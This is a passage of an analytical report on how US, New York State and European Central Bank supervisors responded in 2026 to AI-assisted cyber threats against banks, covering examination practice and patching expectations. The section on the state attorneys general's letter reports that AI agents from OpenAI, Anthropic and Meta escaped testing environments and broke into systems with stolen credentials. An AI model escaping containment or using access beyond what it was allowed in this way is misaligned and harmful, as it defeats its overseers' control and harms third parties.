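The April guidance seems to have remained the main federal text on the subject through September. On September 25, Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in an American Banker opinion article, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026), that recent federal guidance had stopped short of making rules for banks' use of AI, but that examiners already had some tools to make sure these systems operate safely. His description fits SR 26-2. It also fits what Pape (2026) wrote in the same newspaper a day earlier, in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, that the federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

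State supervisors offered their examiners more detail. In mid-September, the state agencies' umbrella group published a set of questions about AI, a list of documents examiners can request, and risk levels for sorting a bank's AI systems. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Examiners do not have to use the material, but a state-chartered community bank could hear more specific questions about AI from its state examiner than any federal text contains.

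### Fewer cyber examinations, more questions about AI

On 20 May, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve and the OCC were pausing some cyber-related examinations of the largest banks. The agencies wanted to give the banks time to strengthen their systems while both banks and regulators tested the new models. The OCC was running its own trial of Mythos.

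JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were among the large banks that had access to Mythos and had set up secretive teams to work with it. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said he thought the bank had hundreds of people working on this full time. Some executives had been alarmed at first by how quickly the model could find weaknesses in code. Noonan and colleagues found that after several weeks of testing, some of the panic had eased and the banks had a long list of repairs to make.

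The best argument for a pause is that examinations take up the time of the same security staff who would make those repairs. The argument against it is that examiners, as outsiders, may notice that a bank is repairing the wrong things. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that examiners were still discussing cybersecurity with the banks and that a delay did not mean less oversight. The OCC declined to comment and the Federal Reserve had no immediate comment, so with only anonymous accounts it is hard to judge how much checking continued.

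The case for a pause is also much stronger at a bank with hundreds of people working on Mythos than at one with two technicians and no access to the model. Noonan and colleagues reported no similar relief for small banks.

On 12 June, Reuters reported that regulators were asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Three people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raised AI in every routine examination, in person and in writing, according to Quartz's summary, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026).

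Examiners were especially interested in AI that banks use to make loans, verify customers' identities and check customers against sanctions lists. They asked what technical limits a bank had placed on a system, how people reviewed its work, and whether the bank had a "kill switch" to shut it down in an emergency. They also asked which employees had the authority to step in, and whether the bank had a written plan for working without the system.

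Examiners asked whether a bank held its AI vendors, and their subcontractors, to standards comparable to its own, and whether it could disconnect from a vendor that attackers had compromised. They also asked whether an AI tool could read or draw conclusions from information it had no permission to use. For example, an assistant built to search a bank's documents for branch staff might reveal details from a confidential personnel file.

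The agencies were mainly gathering facts and had not required any particular practice. Tolomia reports that examiners were adapting their existing tools, including those for model risk, suppliers and consumer protection. Using the model risk tools was awkward because the agencies had just excluded generative and agentic AI from their model risk guidance, SR 26-2. Examiners could still apply the guidance to simpler AI, and they could ask about an AI agent as part of a bank's general risk management. But a bank that answered poorly would not have departed from SR 26-2.

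The pause and the questions are compatible because the pause affected some reviews of how well the largest banks could resist an attack, while the questions were about AI that banks of any size run themselves. JPMorgan, for instance, could have had a cyber examination postponed in May and still have had to explain in June how it would control the AI agents it planned to deploy later in the year, which would work for hours without human help.

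The June questions could not replace the postponed examinations, because a kill switch for a bank's own software does not stop an attacker's AI. The questions about vendors come closest to replacing them, since an attacker can enter a bank through a vendor.

It is unclear whether the postponed examinations have since taken place. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported on 13 October that regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain the risks of AI, but the agencies could have done so without resuming those examinations.

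### A higher bar for criticism

While examiners were asking more about AI, the agencies were making it harder for them to turn their findings into formal demands. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* describes policies that set a higher threshold for issuing and escalating supervisory criticisms. Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the agencies to scrap the policies.

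Under the old approach, an examiner could issue a matter requiring attention to a bank that routinely took three months to install security patches on the computers that run its website, even if nobody had ever broken in. The examiner could treat the delays as poor risk management without first showing that they threatened the bank's finances.

Under the new approach, examiners must show a violation of law or material financial harm that has occurred or is reasonably expected. Otherwise, they can only make an informal supervisory observation. FindKnowDo's *Fed's Bowman Outlines Four Principles for Improving Bank Regulation and Supervision* reports that Bowman recommended such observations for concerns that fall short of a violation.

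The new test has a sensible purpose. Examiners have limited time, and a bank that must answer dozens of criticisms about paperwork may neglect a problem that could ruin it. But a test based on financial harm is poorly suited to catching slow patching, which may even save a bank money until an attacker exploits an unpatched flaw.

AI makes the new test easier for examiners to meet. Models like Mythos Preview can do much of the skilled work of turning a published patch into an attack. An examiner can therefore argue more easily than in 2024 that a three-month delay in patching gives many more attackers time to strike, and that serious losses can reasonably be expected as a result.

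The examiner would still have to show how the delay could affect the bank's own finances. This may be easy if the website handles payments, since an attacker could stop the payments or steal from accounts. If the website only displays customer statements, customers might suffer most of the harm, and she would have to explain how their losses would lead to losses for the bank.

Supervisors may have a stronger legal case against a bank whose whole patching process is weak, because the mandatory standards for protecting customer information require banks to keep up with changing threats. A single late patch would probably not count as a substantive violation.

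Examination records are a security risk because a thief could use a report on a bank's slow patching to decide where to start. Banks had asked the agencies to protect such data better, and the agencies responded partly by promising in July to report their own breaches. Pape judged that the agencies had done half of what the banks wanted.

### Tailored supervision, and a call for stricter rules

Bowman argued for flexible oversight in two speeches in July. On 7 July, she spoke at an online event of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, about its draft report on how financial firms can adopt AI responsibly. She had started the project and chairs the FSB committee that oversaw it. The report contains 12 sound practices, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*, and the FSB accepted comments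 on it until 22 July.

In *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, Bowman (2026) argued that controls should depend on what a bank uses AI for and how important that use is to its business or its legal duties. She said lower-risk uses should receive "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch", and that practices suited to a large institution with complex AI are not appropriate for a small one with simple AI. She asked for comments on whether the draft was too prescriptive and whether it had missed any material risks. She also said the practices were not the only responsible way to use AI.

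A week later, Bowman said in a pre-recorded speech that supervision should not hinder banks' use of AI because the technology could bring more people into the financial system (PYMNTS, *Fed's Bowman Says Tailored AI Supervision Drives Financial Inclusion*). *Fed's Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reported her view that AI could expand access to credit and that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology.

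Her argument works well for the AI that banks choose to use. If a community bank uses a chatbot to summarise internal memos, it would be wasteful to demand the controls that a large bank needs for AI that approves mortgages. A bank with few employees might give up on the chatbot, and such demands could also discourage it from buying AI tools that would improve its security.

A bank's exposure to AI attacks does not depend on how much AI it uses. A four-branch bank that uses no AI would count as low-risk on Bowman's scale, yet an attacker with a powerful model could still find a missing security check on its statement page. The failure of one small bank would rarely endanger the financial system, so size helps predict the consequences of a break-in. It is less useful for predicting the likelihood of one, particularly when many small banks depend on the same core processor.

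State attorneys general wanted firmer action, though mostly against AI companies. On 24 September, the day the Federal Reserve issued the latest version of its supervisory principles, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately. They represented 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. They wrote that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system", along with critical infrastructure and national security, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026).

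Their main example was an incident from July. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online, reported an attack by an unknown party. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their agents had also reached the open internet and acted dangerously and unlawfully. The attorneys general blamed companies' training methods, which reward models for reaching their goals and can lead them to act recklessly.

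The incident matters to banks because stolen credentials also work against them, and because no criminal had to direct the agents. The attorneys general described the threat to the financial system as something that could happen soon, and did not claim that AI agents had already broken into a bank.

State officials asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing and government-led investigations of incidents, with public findings. They wanted AI companies to have experienced leaders who could make safety decisions without putting profit first, and called for international cooperation to control the pace of AI development. They also asked Congress not to override state laws and to let them enforce the federal protections, which would increase their own power.

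Pape contrasts the letter with the federal agencies' decision to keep agentic AI outside their guidance, and writes that the attorneys general wanted Congress to "move the opposite way". The two sides disagree about how urgently the government should write rules for AI, but Bowman was discussing how to supervise banks, while the attorneys general were discussing how to regulate the companies that build AI. Congress could adopt everything in the letter without changing what an examiner may demand of a bank that is three months behind on its software patches.

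## What New York State and the European Central Bank asked of banks

In the spring and summer of 2026, the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) and the European Central Bank (ECB) told banks to fix software flaws faster because attackers would soon have better AI. Federal examiners had been asking mostly about the AI that banks run themselves. A bank three months behind on its patches was therefore likely to hear more about the delay from NYDFS or the ECB than from the Federal Reserve.

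### The New York letters

On 21 May, a day after Bloomberg reported the pause in some federal cyber examinations, NYDFS issued two letters to the firms it regulates. One is an advisory on frontier AI models for chief information security officers, the executives who run a firm's security. The other has a longer list of measures and covers any "heightened" threat environment, which could also arise from a war or another political crisis.

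The letters cover New York-chartered banks and trust companies, New York-licensed branches of foreign banks, insurers, brokers and licensed cryptocurrency businesses, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026). National banks are not on the list because their charters are federal. Core processors are not directly subject to the state's rules, but a bank may pass some of its duties to its processor by contract.

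The department warned that some models "amplify the potency, scale, and speed" of finding vulnerabilities and exploits. Few people could use such models in May, and the department wanted firms to prepare before more people could. The passages that law firms quote do not name a model, but Willkie's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks from Frontier AI* (2026) says Mythos likely prompted the advisory.

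The guidance sorts its measures into three categories:

- **Reducing the attack surface**, meaning the number of places where an attacker could get in. Firms should quickly fix flaws that attackers are known to have used, especially on systems that face the internet. They should turn off network connections they do not need, divide their networks so that an intruder cannot move freely, and review accounts with special privileges. They should also use phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and check a person's identity carefully before registering a new login device. Otherwise, a thief with a stolen password could register his own phone.
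- **Detecting threats and getting ready for them.** Firms should run up-to-date tools that spot intruders, keep logs of activity on their systems and act promptly on alerts. They should train staff to recognise deception, watch the code they get from outside suppliers and talk to their most important suppliers about the heightened risk.
- **Resilience and response.** Firms should test whether their backups work and how long a recovery takes, rehearse their incident plans, and decide how to communicate with people during a long outage.

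For frontier AI, the department asked firms to reconsider how they rate the danger of known flaws and whether they fix them soon enough. It also suggested that firms keep "dependency maps" of the suppliers and systems they rely on and have people check AI-written code before using it. Orrick's *NYDFS issues dual advisories on 'frontier AI' cybersecurity risks* (2026) adds that firms should consider replacing outdated systems. The department did not specify how many days firms have to install a patch.

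### How much force the letters have

The department stated that the letters create no new legal requirements, and its guidance offers practices for firms to consider. Banks would still be unwise to ignore the letters, because New York already has a detailed cybersecurity regulation, Part 500. Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026) explains how the letters relate to the regulation.

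Suppose the four-branch bank has a New York charter and a written policy of patching its website within 90 days. Part 500 requires the bank to review its risk assessment at least once a year and whenever a change in technology materially alters its cyber risk. The department has told the bank that frontier AI may be such a change. If the bank concludes in its updated assessment that attackers can turn a published patch into an exploit much faster than before, it has to reconsider the 90 days, because Part 500 requires it to base its security programme on the assessment. The regulation also explicitly requires the bank to "timely remediate vulnerabilities", starting with the riskiest.

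If the bank does nothing, an examiner could cite it for an outdated risk assessment or late repairs, both of which Part 500 covers, and use the letter to show that the bank knew about the change. Sidley notes that the department has cited earlier industry letters in consent orders, the settlements that end enforcement cases. Davis Wright Tremaine expects examiners to ask whether a firm has tightened its patching timelines and mapped its critical suppliers.

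New York's route is more direct than the federal one. Federal examiners must meet a higher threshold before criticizing a bank, and the federal security standards contain no comparable sentence about timely repairs. In 2023, New York chose not to add a separate AI section to Part 500, saying firms should deal with AI threats through their risk assessments. It could therefore respond to Mythos within weeks without writing a rule.

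One weakness of the guidance is that it treats the danger as a departure from normal conditions. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS issues guidance in a heightened cybersecurity environment* (2026) predicts that as companies release more models, the heightened environment "will become the new normal". A firm can patch faster for a few weeks by putting staff on extra shifts, but it needs a larger budget to do so permanently.

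Amendments to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act also let the department make and enforce rules on how large frontier AI developers manage risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. On the day the letters came out, President Trump postponed signing an order that would have set up a voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws, saying it might hinder AI development.

### The ECB's warnings in May

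The ECB directly supervises the eurozone's "significant institutions", roughly its 111 largest banks, and national authorities supervise most of the rest. In May, when euro area banks had no access to Mythos, Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, told them that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction". He said this in an interview on 13 May, according to a Reuters report carried by Aaj News, *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026).

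The ECB then called the major lenders to an urgent meeting in the last week of May. It planned to encourage US banks with access to Mythos to share what they had learned with European banks, according to National Technology News' *ECB presses banks over AI-driven cybersecurity risks*, which cited the Financial Times. Elderson told the Financial Times that the ECB had been raising many of the same security problems with banks for years, and that AI had made them more urgent.

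Luis de Guindos, the ECB's outgoing vice-president, said at the time of the meeting that banks were broadly not ready for models like Mythos. He wanted them to spend more on defence and patch on time, according to CPO Magazine's *ECB Warning to Euro Banks*. In *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*, Pape (2026) contrasted the ECB's action with that of US regulators, who had set "no formal expectations". That is fair regarding federal demands, although the OCC had recommended timely patching and multi-factor authentication in its spring risk report.

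### The plans due on 31 October

Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the significant institutions on 7 July, the same day that Bowman called for a lighter touch on low-risk uses of AI. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), gave them until 31 October to submit an action plan.

Buch asked banks for a plan by the end of October, and each bank could propose its own timetable for the repairs. She did tell banks to deal "without delay" with weaknesses that the ECB had already found, for instance during inspections or in its 2024 test of how banks would recover from a cyberattack. The headline of Pape (2026), *ECB tells banks*, made the October deadline sound stricter than it was by presenting it as the date for fixing "AI cyber gaps".

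Pape also reported that the demand covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley. At least three of the four had access to Mythos through their American operations. Their European managers still had to explain their defences to the ECB in writing, while the Federal Reserve and the OCC were postponing some cyber examinations of the largest US banks.

Each plan had to list concrete measures, the people responsible for them, and the money, staff and time they would need. In the short term, Buch wanted banks to start with internet-facing systems. To do this, a bank first has to know what it runs, including software from suppliers and open-source components that its programmers may have added years ago. She also wanted banks to prepare to install more patches, more often, and to require rapid repairs in their contracts with technology suppliers. Boards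 had to consider whether their banks had enough staff and money for this.

Buch based her longer-term measures on the assumption that some attackers will get through. She suggested dividing networks into small sections and checking users and devices continuously instead of trusting everyone who has logged in once. She asked banks to replace technology that its makers no longer support, or to protect it if they could not replace it. She also recommended that staff practice responding to very fast attacks, the loss of a cloud provider, and an intruder who uses a previously unknown flaw.

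Buch presented most of these actions as suggestions for banks to consider. The binding law behind them is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and sets common rules for managing technology risk at financial firms. The law firm A&O Shearman's client note *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) calls the letter European banking supervisors' most direct response so far to the new models. The firm expects Germany's BaFin and other national authorities to make comparable demands of the banks they supervise, which would extend the approach to smaller banks.

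### What happened after the deadline

Banks sent the ECB their plans, but the ECB had published no results by early December. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), a note for eurozone finance ministers dated 9 November, says supervisors were "now assessing these plans" and would share examples of good practice. It does not state how many banks missed the deadline or submitted a poor plan. Buch had promised that each bank's supervisory team would discuss the plan with the bank and monitor progress, and that the ECB would compare all the plans and tell banks what it learned.

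A more worrying figure came out on 20 November from a separate exercise, the ECB's annual review of each bank's risks. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reported that the latest review found deficiencies in cybersecurity and information technology at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. Three weeks was too short for the new plans to have changed much, so the 92% figure is weak evidence of whether the July letter worked. It supports Elderson's complaint that the problems were old, though a "deficiency" can be minor and an examiner who looks hard will find one at most banks.

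### The three approaches compared

The Federal Reserve's column describes Bowman's Denver speech, as Campbell reported it.

| | Federal Reserve | New York | ECB |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Form** | Speech, 29 September | Two industry letters, 21 May | Letter to chief executives, 7 July |
| **Legal force** | None; existing federal security standards still apply | No new requirements; Part 500 is binding | Supervisory demand backed by DORA, which is binding |
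| **Deadline** | None | None | 31 October, for an action plan |
| **Banks covered** | Community banks were the audience | State-chartered banks, licensed branches of foreign banks | About 111 large eurozone banks, including units of US banks |
| **Small banks** | Oversight should fit size and complexity | Measures depend on each firm's circumstances | Mostly outside the letter; national authorities supervise them |

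The ECB made the firmest demand, but only of banks that can afford large security teams. A European bank with four branches would not normally have had to submit a plan, though it would still have had to follow DORA. New York's letters also cover smaller banks, and a small state-chartered bank there has the clearest legal reason of the three to shorten its patching times.

### The case for and against deadlines

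Supporters of a firm date can point to the speed of the threat. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the EU's whole financial system, warned that the time to respond to an attack had shrunk from days to minutes, according to Central Banking's *ECB tells banks to plan for AI-related collapse in cyber defences*. Elderson's argument against waiting for access to Mythos applies equally to banks waiting for clearer guidance. In the United States, Senator Warren has not asked for such a deadline, but she wants examiners to be free to criticise banks earlier because of AI.

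A common date also lets a supervisor compare banks. If a hundred banks submit plans in the same month, the ECB can see that one expects to patch its website in two days and another in six weeks, or that thirty depend on the same supplier. It would learn this more slowly from examinations spread over several years.

However, writing a plan takes up the time of the people who install patches, which was also an argument for the American pause in examinations. Buch responded to this concern by moving the ECB's annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027. She also offered to adjust inspections case by case, including the deadlines for some older repairs unrelated to the new threat. In effect, the ECB postponed one piece of paperwork to make room for another that it considered more useful, which seems reasonable for the large banks that received her letter.

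Detailed demands can also go out of date. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) says US regulators have signalled that AI moves too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but he argues that banks still have to face the risks. The regulators' view is partly supported by the timing of OpenAI's announcement of Astra's "Critical" rating, which came between Buch's letter and her deadline. A plan that a bank drafted in August could already have underestimated attackers. But Buch asked for things like complete inventories and faster patching, which a bank needs whichever model an attacker uses. A rule that named particular models or set a fixed number of days would go out of date much sooner.

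ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) criticizes the ECB for pressing banks to respond to Mythos when it could not get them access to it, and reports that talks between the EU and Anthropic had stalled by 22 May. European banks were at a disadvantage, because American banks with access to Mythos could use it to search much of the same software for vulnerabilities. The criticism applies less to the July letter, because Buch recommended AI tools only "where appropriate" and most of the work it asks for requires no frontier model.

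## What Bowman told community banks on 29 September 2026

Bowman's audience in Denver came from much smaller banks than those that received Buch's letter. A bank that small may have one or two people looking after its technology, often alongside other duties.

### The workshop

Five Reserve Banks, the regional arms of the Federal Reserve, ran the workshop on 29 and 30 September at the Kansas City Fed's Denver branch. The Chicago Fed's *2026 Community Bank Cyber Workshop* (2026) lists the hosts as Chicago, Kansas City, Minneapolis, St. Louis and San Francisco. They planned talks, panel discussions, time for bankers to meet security specialists, and a table-top exercise, in which people talk through an imaginary attack. Participants might have to decide, for example, whether to shut down online banking on a payday because an intruder may be in the system.

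This was the fourth annual workshop. The first, in February 2023, had three hosts and was for the Midwest. In *Welcoming Remarks*, Bowman (2023) told that audience that criminals had already attacked community banks with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, and that some bankers had trouble finding and keeping staff. She also said that a bank and its regulator should start discussing cyber risk before an attack, according to regreport.info's *Banks need understanding of risks when bringing on new tech* (2023).

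The workshops give them a chance to have that discussion outside an examination. The Chicago Fed's *Community Banking* (2026) describes another chance, an October 2025 symposium that was run jointly with the FDIC, the OCC and the state supervisors' umbrella group and also covered cyber risk.

Bowman (2026) greeted the Denver audience as a returning speaker in *Opening remarks by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman*. She often addresses bankers by recorded video, as she did at a Kansas City Fed conference in May.

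### What she said

*美联储鲍曼：AI对银行业机遇与风险并存*, by 鲍 (Bao), a reporter for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes Bowman's prepared text in detail. Bowman described AI as both a defensive tool and a risk that keeps changing. She thought it had great potential for both attackers and defenders, much as she had said of Mythos in April. Bao does not report any prediction about which side would gain more.

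Bowman recommended ordinary security measures: keeping an up-to-date list of equipment and software, controlling who can use which systems, and having a sound process for finding vulnerabilities and installing patches. She also recommended phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, one that a thief cannot capture through a fake site and reuse. She called these basics the starting point, and a bank could do all of them without buying any AI.

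She also wanted boards and senior managers to take an active part. The mandatory standards for customer information already require a bank to involve its board. Technical staff also need senior support for practical reasons. The technician at a four-branch bank may know that an old server needs replacing, but somebody else controls the budget. If installing an urgent patch means taking online banking down on a Friday afternoon, a senior manager will probably have to accept the complaints.

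Bowman acknowledged that all this preparation could be a heavy burden for community banks. She said this is why supervisors keep adjusting their IT examinations to reflect both a bank's risk profile and new threats. This could mean less work for a small bank or more, since its risk profile may justify a shorter examination, while AI that writes exploits may justify harder questions about patching. Bao's account does not include details of what would change or when.

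It also contains no new rule, deadline or formal guidance, and no offer of money, staff or access to AI models. Unlike the large eurozone banks, the community banks did not have to submit an action plan.

### How the press presented it

The coverage was fairly restrained. PYMNTS used the headline "blessing and threat", and Bao's headline also paired opportunities with risks. In American Banker, Campbell used the headline "proactive risk management" and covered the responsibilities of boards and managers alongside Bowman's call for oversight that fits the bank. The speech was a warning, but Bowman also showed interest in AI as a defence and sympathy for small banks.

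Some of Bao's article is commentary. Bao writes that passive defence can no longer keep up with attackers who use AI, which is a stronger statement than any the article attributes to Bowman. Bao also concludes that supervisors intend to tailor requirements to each bank's size and risk, which seems right because it matches Campbell's report.

Bao mentions the pause in some cyber examinations but doesn't say that Bloomberg's original report was about the largest banks. A community banker who read Bao's article could easily have concluded that his own next examination would be late, but nothing in the article's account of the speech supports that.

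### What had changed since June 2024

On 25 June 2024, Bowman opened the second workshop, in St. Louis, with a speech largely about ransomware. She said employees could be a bank's greatest strength and its weakest link, and that attacks often succeeded because well-meaning employees had their guard down or did not know how to respond. She therefore emphasised training, along with regular testing and exercises such as the one IBM would help run the next day.

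She spent almost as long on suppliers. Criminals had attacked companies that serve banks, disrupting the banks' operations and gaining access to bank customers' information. She recommended the supplier guidance that the three federal agencies issued jointly in 2023 and a newer guide to help community banks apply it.

Bowman mentioned AI only briefly. She listed banks' experiments with it, along with cloud computing and outsourcing, as reasons to have a robust plan for surviving attacks. She said generative AI could transform banks' operations and their customers' experience but was itself vulnerable to cyberthreats. A panel of IT examiners was due to discuss AI risks that afternoon. Bowman treated AI as another system that a bank might install and have to protect, and she did not mention criminals using it to break in. This was reasonable at the time, since even the best models were still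 poor at hacking.

Attackers' use of AI was a main subject of Bowman's September 2026 speech in Denver, and her advice had changed since 2024 in ways that fit the new threat. She now included patches and lists of equipment and software among the basics, none of which she had mentioned in her 2024 remarks. Patching late is riskier once a model can turn the published fix into an attack.

Her advice on logins had also become more demanding. In 2024 she said that ten years earlier few community banks had required multi-factor authentication for accounts with special privileges, or kept backups that nobody could alter. Both had since become standard. In Denver she asked for authentication that resists phishing. Many older methods, such as codes sent by text message, are vulnerable to it.

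Bao does not mention ransomware, staff training or suppliers in a short news article on the Denver speech, but Bowman may have discussed them. If Bowman left out suppliers, that was an important omission, because the four-branch bank depends on its core processor to fix the statement page.

Bowman raised the same concern about cost in both years. In 2024 she said that maintaining a cybersecurity programme could feel "especially challenging and financially burdensome" for community banks. She mostly offered them information then, including online "office hours" about the supplier guidance and a session with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal civilian cyber agency. In Denver she talked about changing the examinations. She had not been in charge of them as an ordinary Board member in 2024, but as Vice Chair for Supervision she had much more influence over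 how the Federal Reserve conducts its own.

### How an IT examination works

The law generally requires a full on-site examination of each bank every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank is in good condition and has less than $3 billion in assets. Supervisors usually review a small bank's technology during these examinations. A small, healthy bank that finished an examination in March 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, might not have another until September 2027.

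The FDIC, the Federal Reserve and state agencies share a set of procedures from 2016 called the Information Technology Risk Examination program, or InTREx. The OCC has its own procedures, which cover much the same topics.

Under InTREx, the bank fills in a questionnaire before the examiners arrive, describing the systems it runs, the services it buys and any major changes since the last visit. The examiners use the answers to decide which subjects to cover and how much expertise to bring. For example, a bank that writes its own software needs a closer look than one that buys everything from a core processor.

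They then ask for documents. At the four-branch bank, these would probably include:

- the risk assessment, the list of equipment and software, and a diagram of the network
- recent patch reports, vulnerability scans and penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in
- internal and external audit reports, with a record of which problems the bank has fixed
- the incident plan and proof that the bank has tried restoring its systems from backups
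- the core processor's contract and the bank's own reviews of the company
- board minutes that show what the directors learned about security and what they decided

The examiners compare these papers with one another and with what employees tell them. Suppose the bank's policy is to install critical patches within 30 days, and its latest report shows that every computer met the target. An examiner might pick ten machines from the network diagram and look for them in the report. If two are missing, the bank has probably left them off its equipment list, and nobody knows whether they have the patches. A reviewer who read only the written policy would have found nothing wrong.

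Examiners have traditionally expressed their conclusions through the Uniform Rating System for Information Technology, which the agencies last revised in 1999. They rate the bank in four areas:

| Area | What the examiner might ask at a four-branch bank |
|---|---|
| **Audit** | Does somebody independent check the security work and report to the board? |
| **Management** | Do directors and managers understand the risks, plan for them and oversee suppliers? |
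| **Development and acquisition** | Does the bank test new systems and changes before it relies on them? |
| **Support and delivery** | Do daily operations work, including access controls, patching and backups? |

The examiners score each area from 1, the best, to 5. They also give an overall score on the same scale, based on judgment rather than an average, so excellent backups would not necessarily make up for a board that ignored two years of audit findings. A score of 3 or worse signals supervisory concern, and weak technology can also lower the management part of the bank's general rating. The scores, like supervisory criticisms, are confidential.

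Federal agencies can also examine the core processor. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets them inspect companies that perform certain services for banks, and client banks can obtain the reports. This matters for software flaws because one examination may cover code that hundreds of small banks depend on but few could inspect themselves.

Examiners began asking about AI more recently, and their questions mostly concern the AI that a bank runs itself. A bank that uses no AI could answer most of them quickly. The examiner would learn more about the bank's exposure to attackers from its patch reports.

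### The tool that the agencies retired

Until August 2025, many small banks prepared for examinations with the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which Bowman now chairs, had published it in 2015 as a voluntary self-assessment. A bank first estimated its inherent risk from things like the number of its internet connections and the services it offered online. It then marked which of a long list of statements about its security were true. Its managers could compare the two results to see whether the bank's defences suited its risk.

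The tool's lowest level, "baseline", already included keeping an inventory of hardware and software and installing patches promptly. In Denver, Bowman was asking for some things that supervisors had described to the same banks eleven years earlier. This suggests that small banks have had trouble doing the basics consistently despite having published advice, or at least that supervisors think so.

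The council retired the tool on 31 August 2025 and did not replace it. It had announced the decision a year earlier, saying newer government and industry resources were available, and left each bank to choose among them. The government resources are the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which organises security work under six broad functions, and a shorter set of performance goals from CISA. The council also mentioned two private resources: the Cyber Risk Institute's Profile, which adapts such frameworks to financial firms, and the Center for Internet Security's Controls, a prioritised list of practical measures.

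Any of these is more current than the old tool. A bank with a good security officer may welcome the choice, but choosing is extra work for a bank without one. The old tool also gave small banks and their examiners a common vocabulary. An examiner may now see one bank's answers organised by the six federal functions and the next bank's as a list of technical controls, which makes it harder to notice when both have the same weakness.

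### What tailoring could change

Supervisors already tailor these examinations to some extent, since the initial questionnaire determines how much they review. They could go further by cutting questions that a simple bank answers the same way every time. If the four-branch bank writes no software, an examiner gains little from reading its policy on software development, and would do better to check how long the bank took to install its last five critical patches.

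They could also ask for less paperwork and more direct evidence. A small bank may pay a consultant to write forty pages of policies mainly because it expects an examiner to request them. A dated list of patches taken from the bank's systems costs less to produce and is harder to embellish. Tailoring requests this way would reduce the burden Bowman described and give examiners more information about the threat.

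Simply asking fewer questions would be riskier. The examiner in the earlier example found the two missing computers only because she had time to compare two documents. If the agencies had halved the length of her visit, she might have accepted the patch report, and those computers could have gone unpatched until the next exam 18 months later.

The examination calendar is probably the hardest part to reconcile with AI. Examiners can test whether a bank has good habits when they visit, but attackers may be able to exploit a newly published flaw within days. Between visits, supervisors could also call banks briefly when a dangerous flaw appears in widely used software, or ask core processors to report how many of their client banks have installed the fix. Either would take little of a small bank's time.

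Examiners also need to be able to act on the answers they get. Under the higher threshold that the agencies adopted in 2026, an examiner who finds slow patching may be able to make only an informal observation. Better questions would still help, but less at a bank whose managers are content to leave the problem until the next visit than at one whose managers want to improve.

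## How the defences Bowman named work against AI-assisted attacks

The four defences that Bao lists from Bowman's speech are an inventory of systems, phishing-resistant logins, identity and access controls, and patching. All four predate generative AI, and they work the same way whether a person or an AI agent is attacking. But AI can shorten the time a bank has to react, so a defence that depends on an employee noticing something and acting quickly loses more of its value than one that works without anyone stepping in.

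### An inventory of systems

An inventory lists the equipment, software and online services a bank uses. A useful entry for a server gives its software and version, the data it holds, whether outsiders can reach it from the internet, who at the bank is responsible for it, and which company supplies its patches.

A technician needs several sources to build the list, because each one misses something. A scan of the bank's network finds devices that are switched on, including forgotten ones. Purchase records show unused laptops and forgotten subscriptions. Login records show which online services employees use. The technician compares these sources, looks into every mismatch and gives each item an owner. The bank then has to update the list whenever it buys, changes or retires something, or the list will be wrong within months.

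The list is mainly useful when a supplier announces a serious flaw, because the technician can find out in minutes whether the bank has the product and where. It does not stop an attack by itself.

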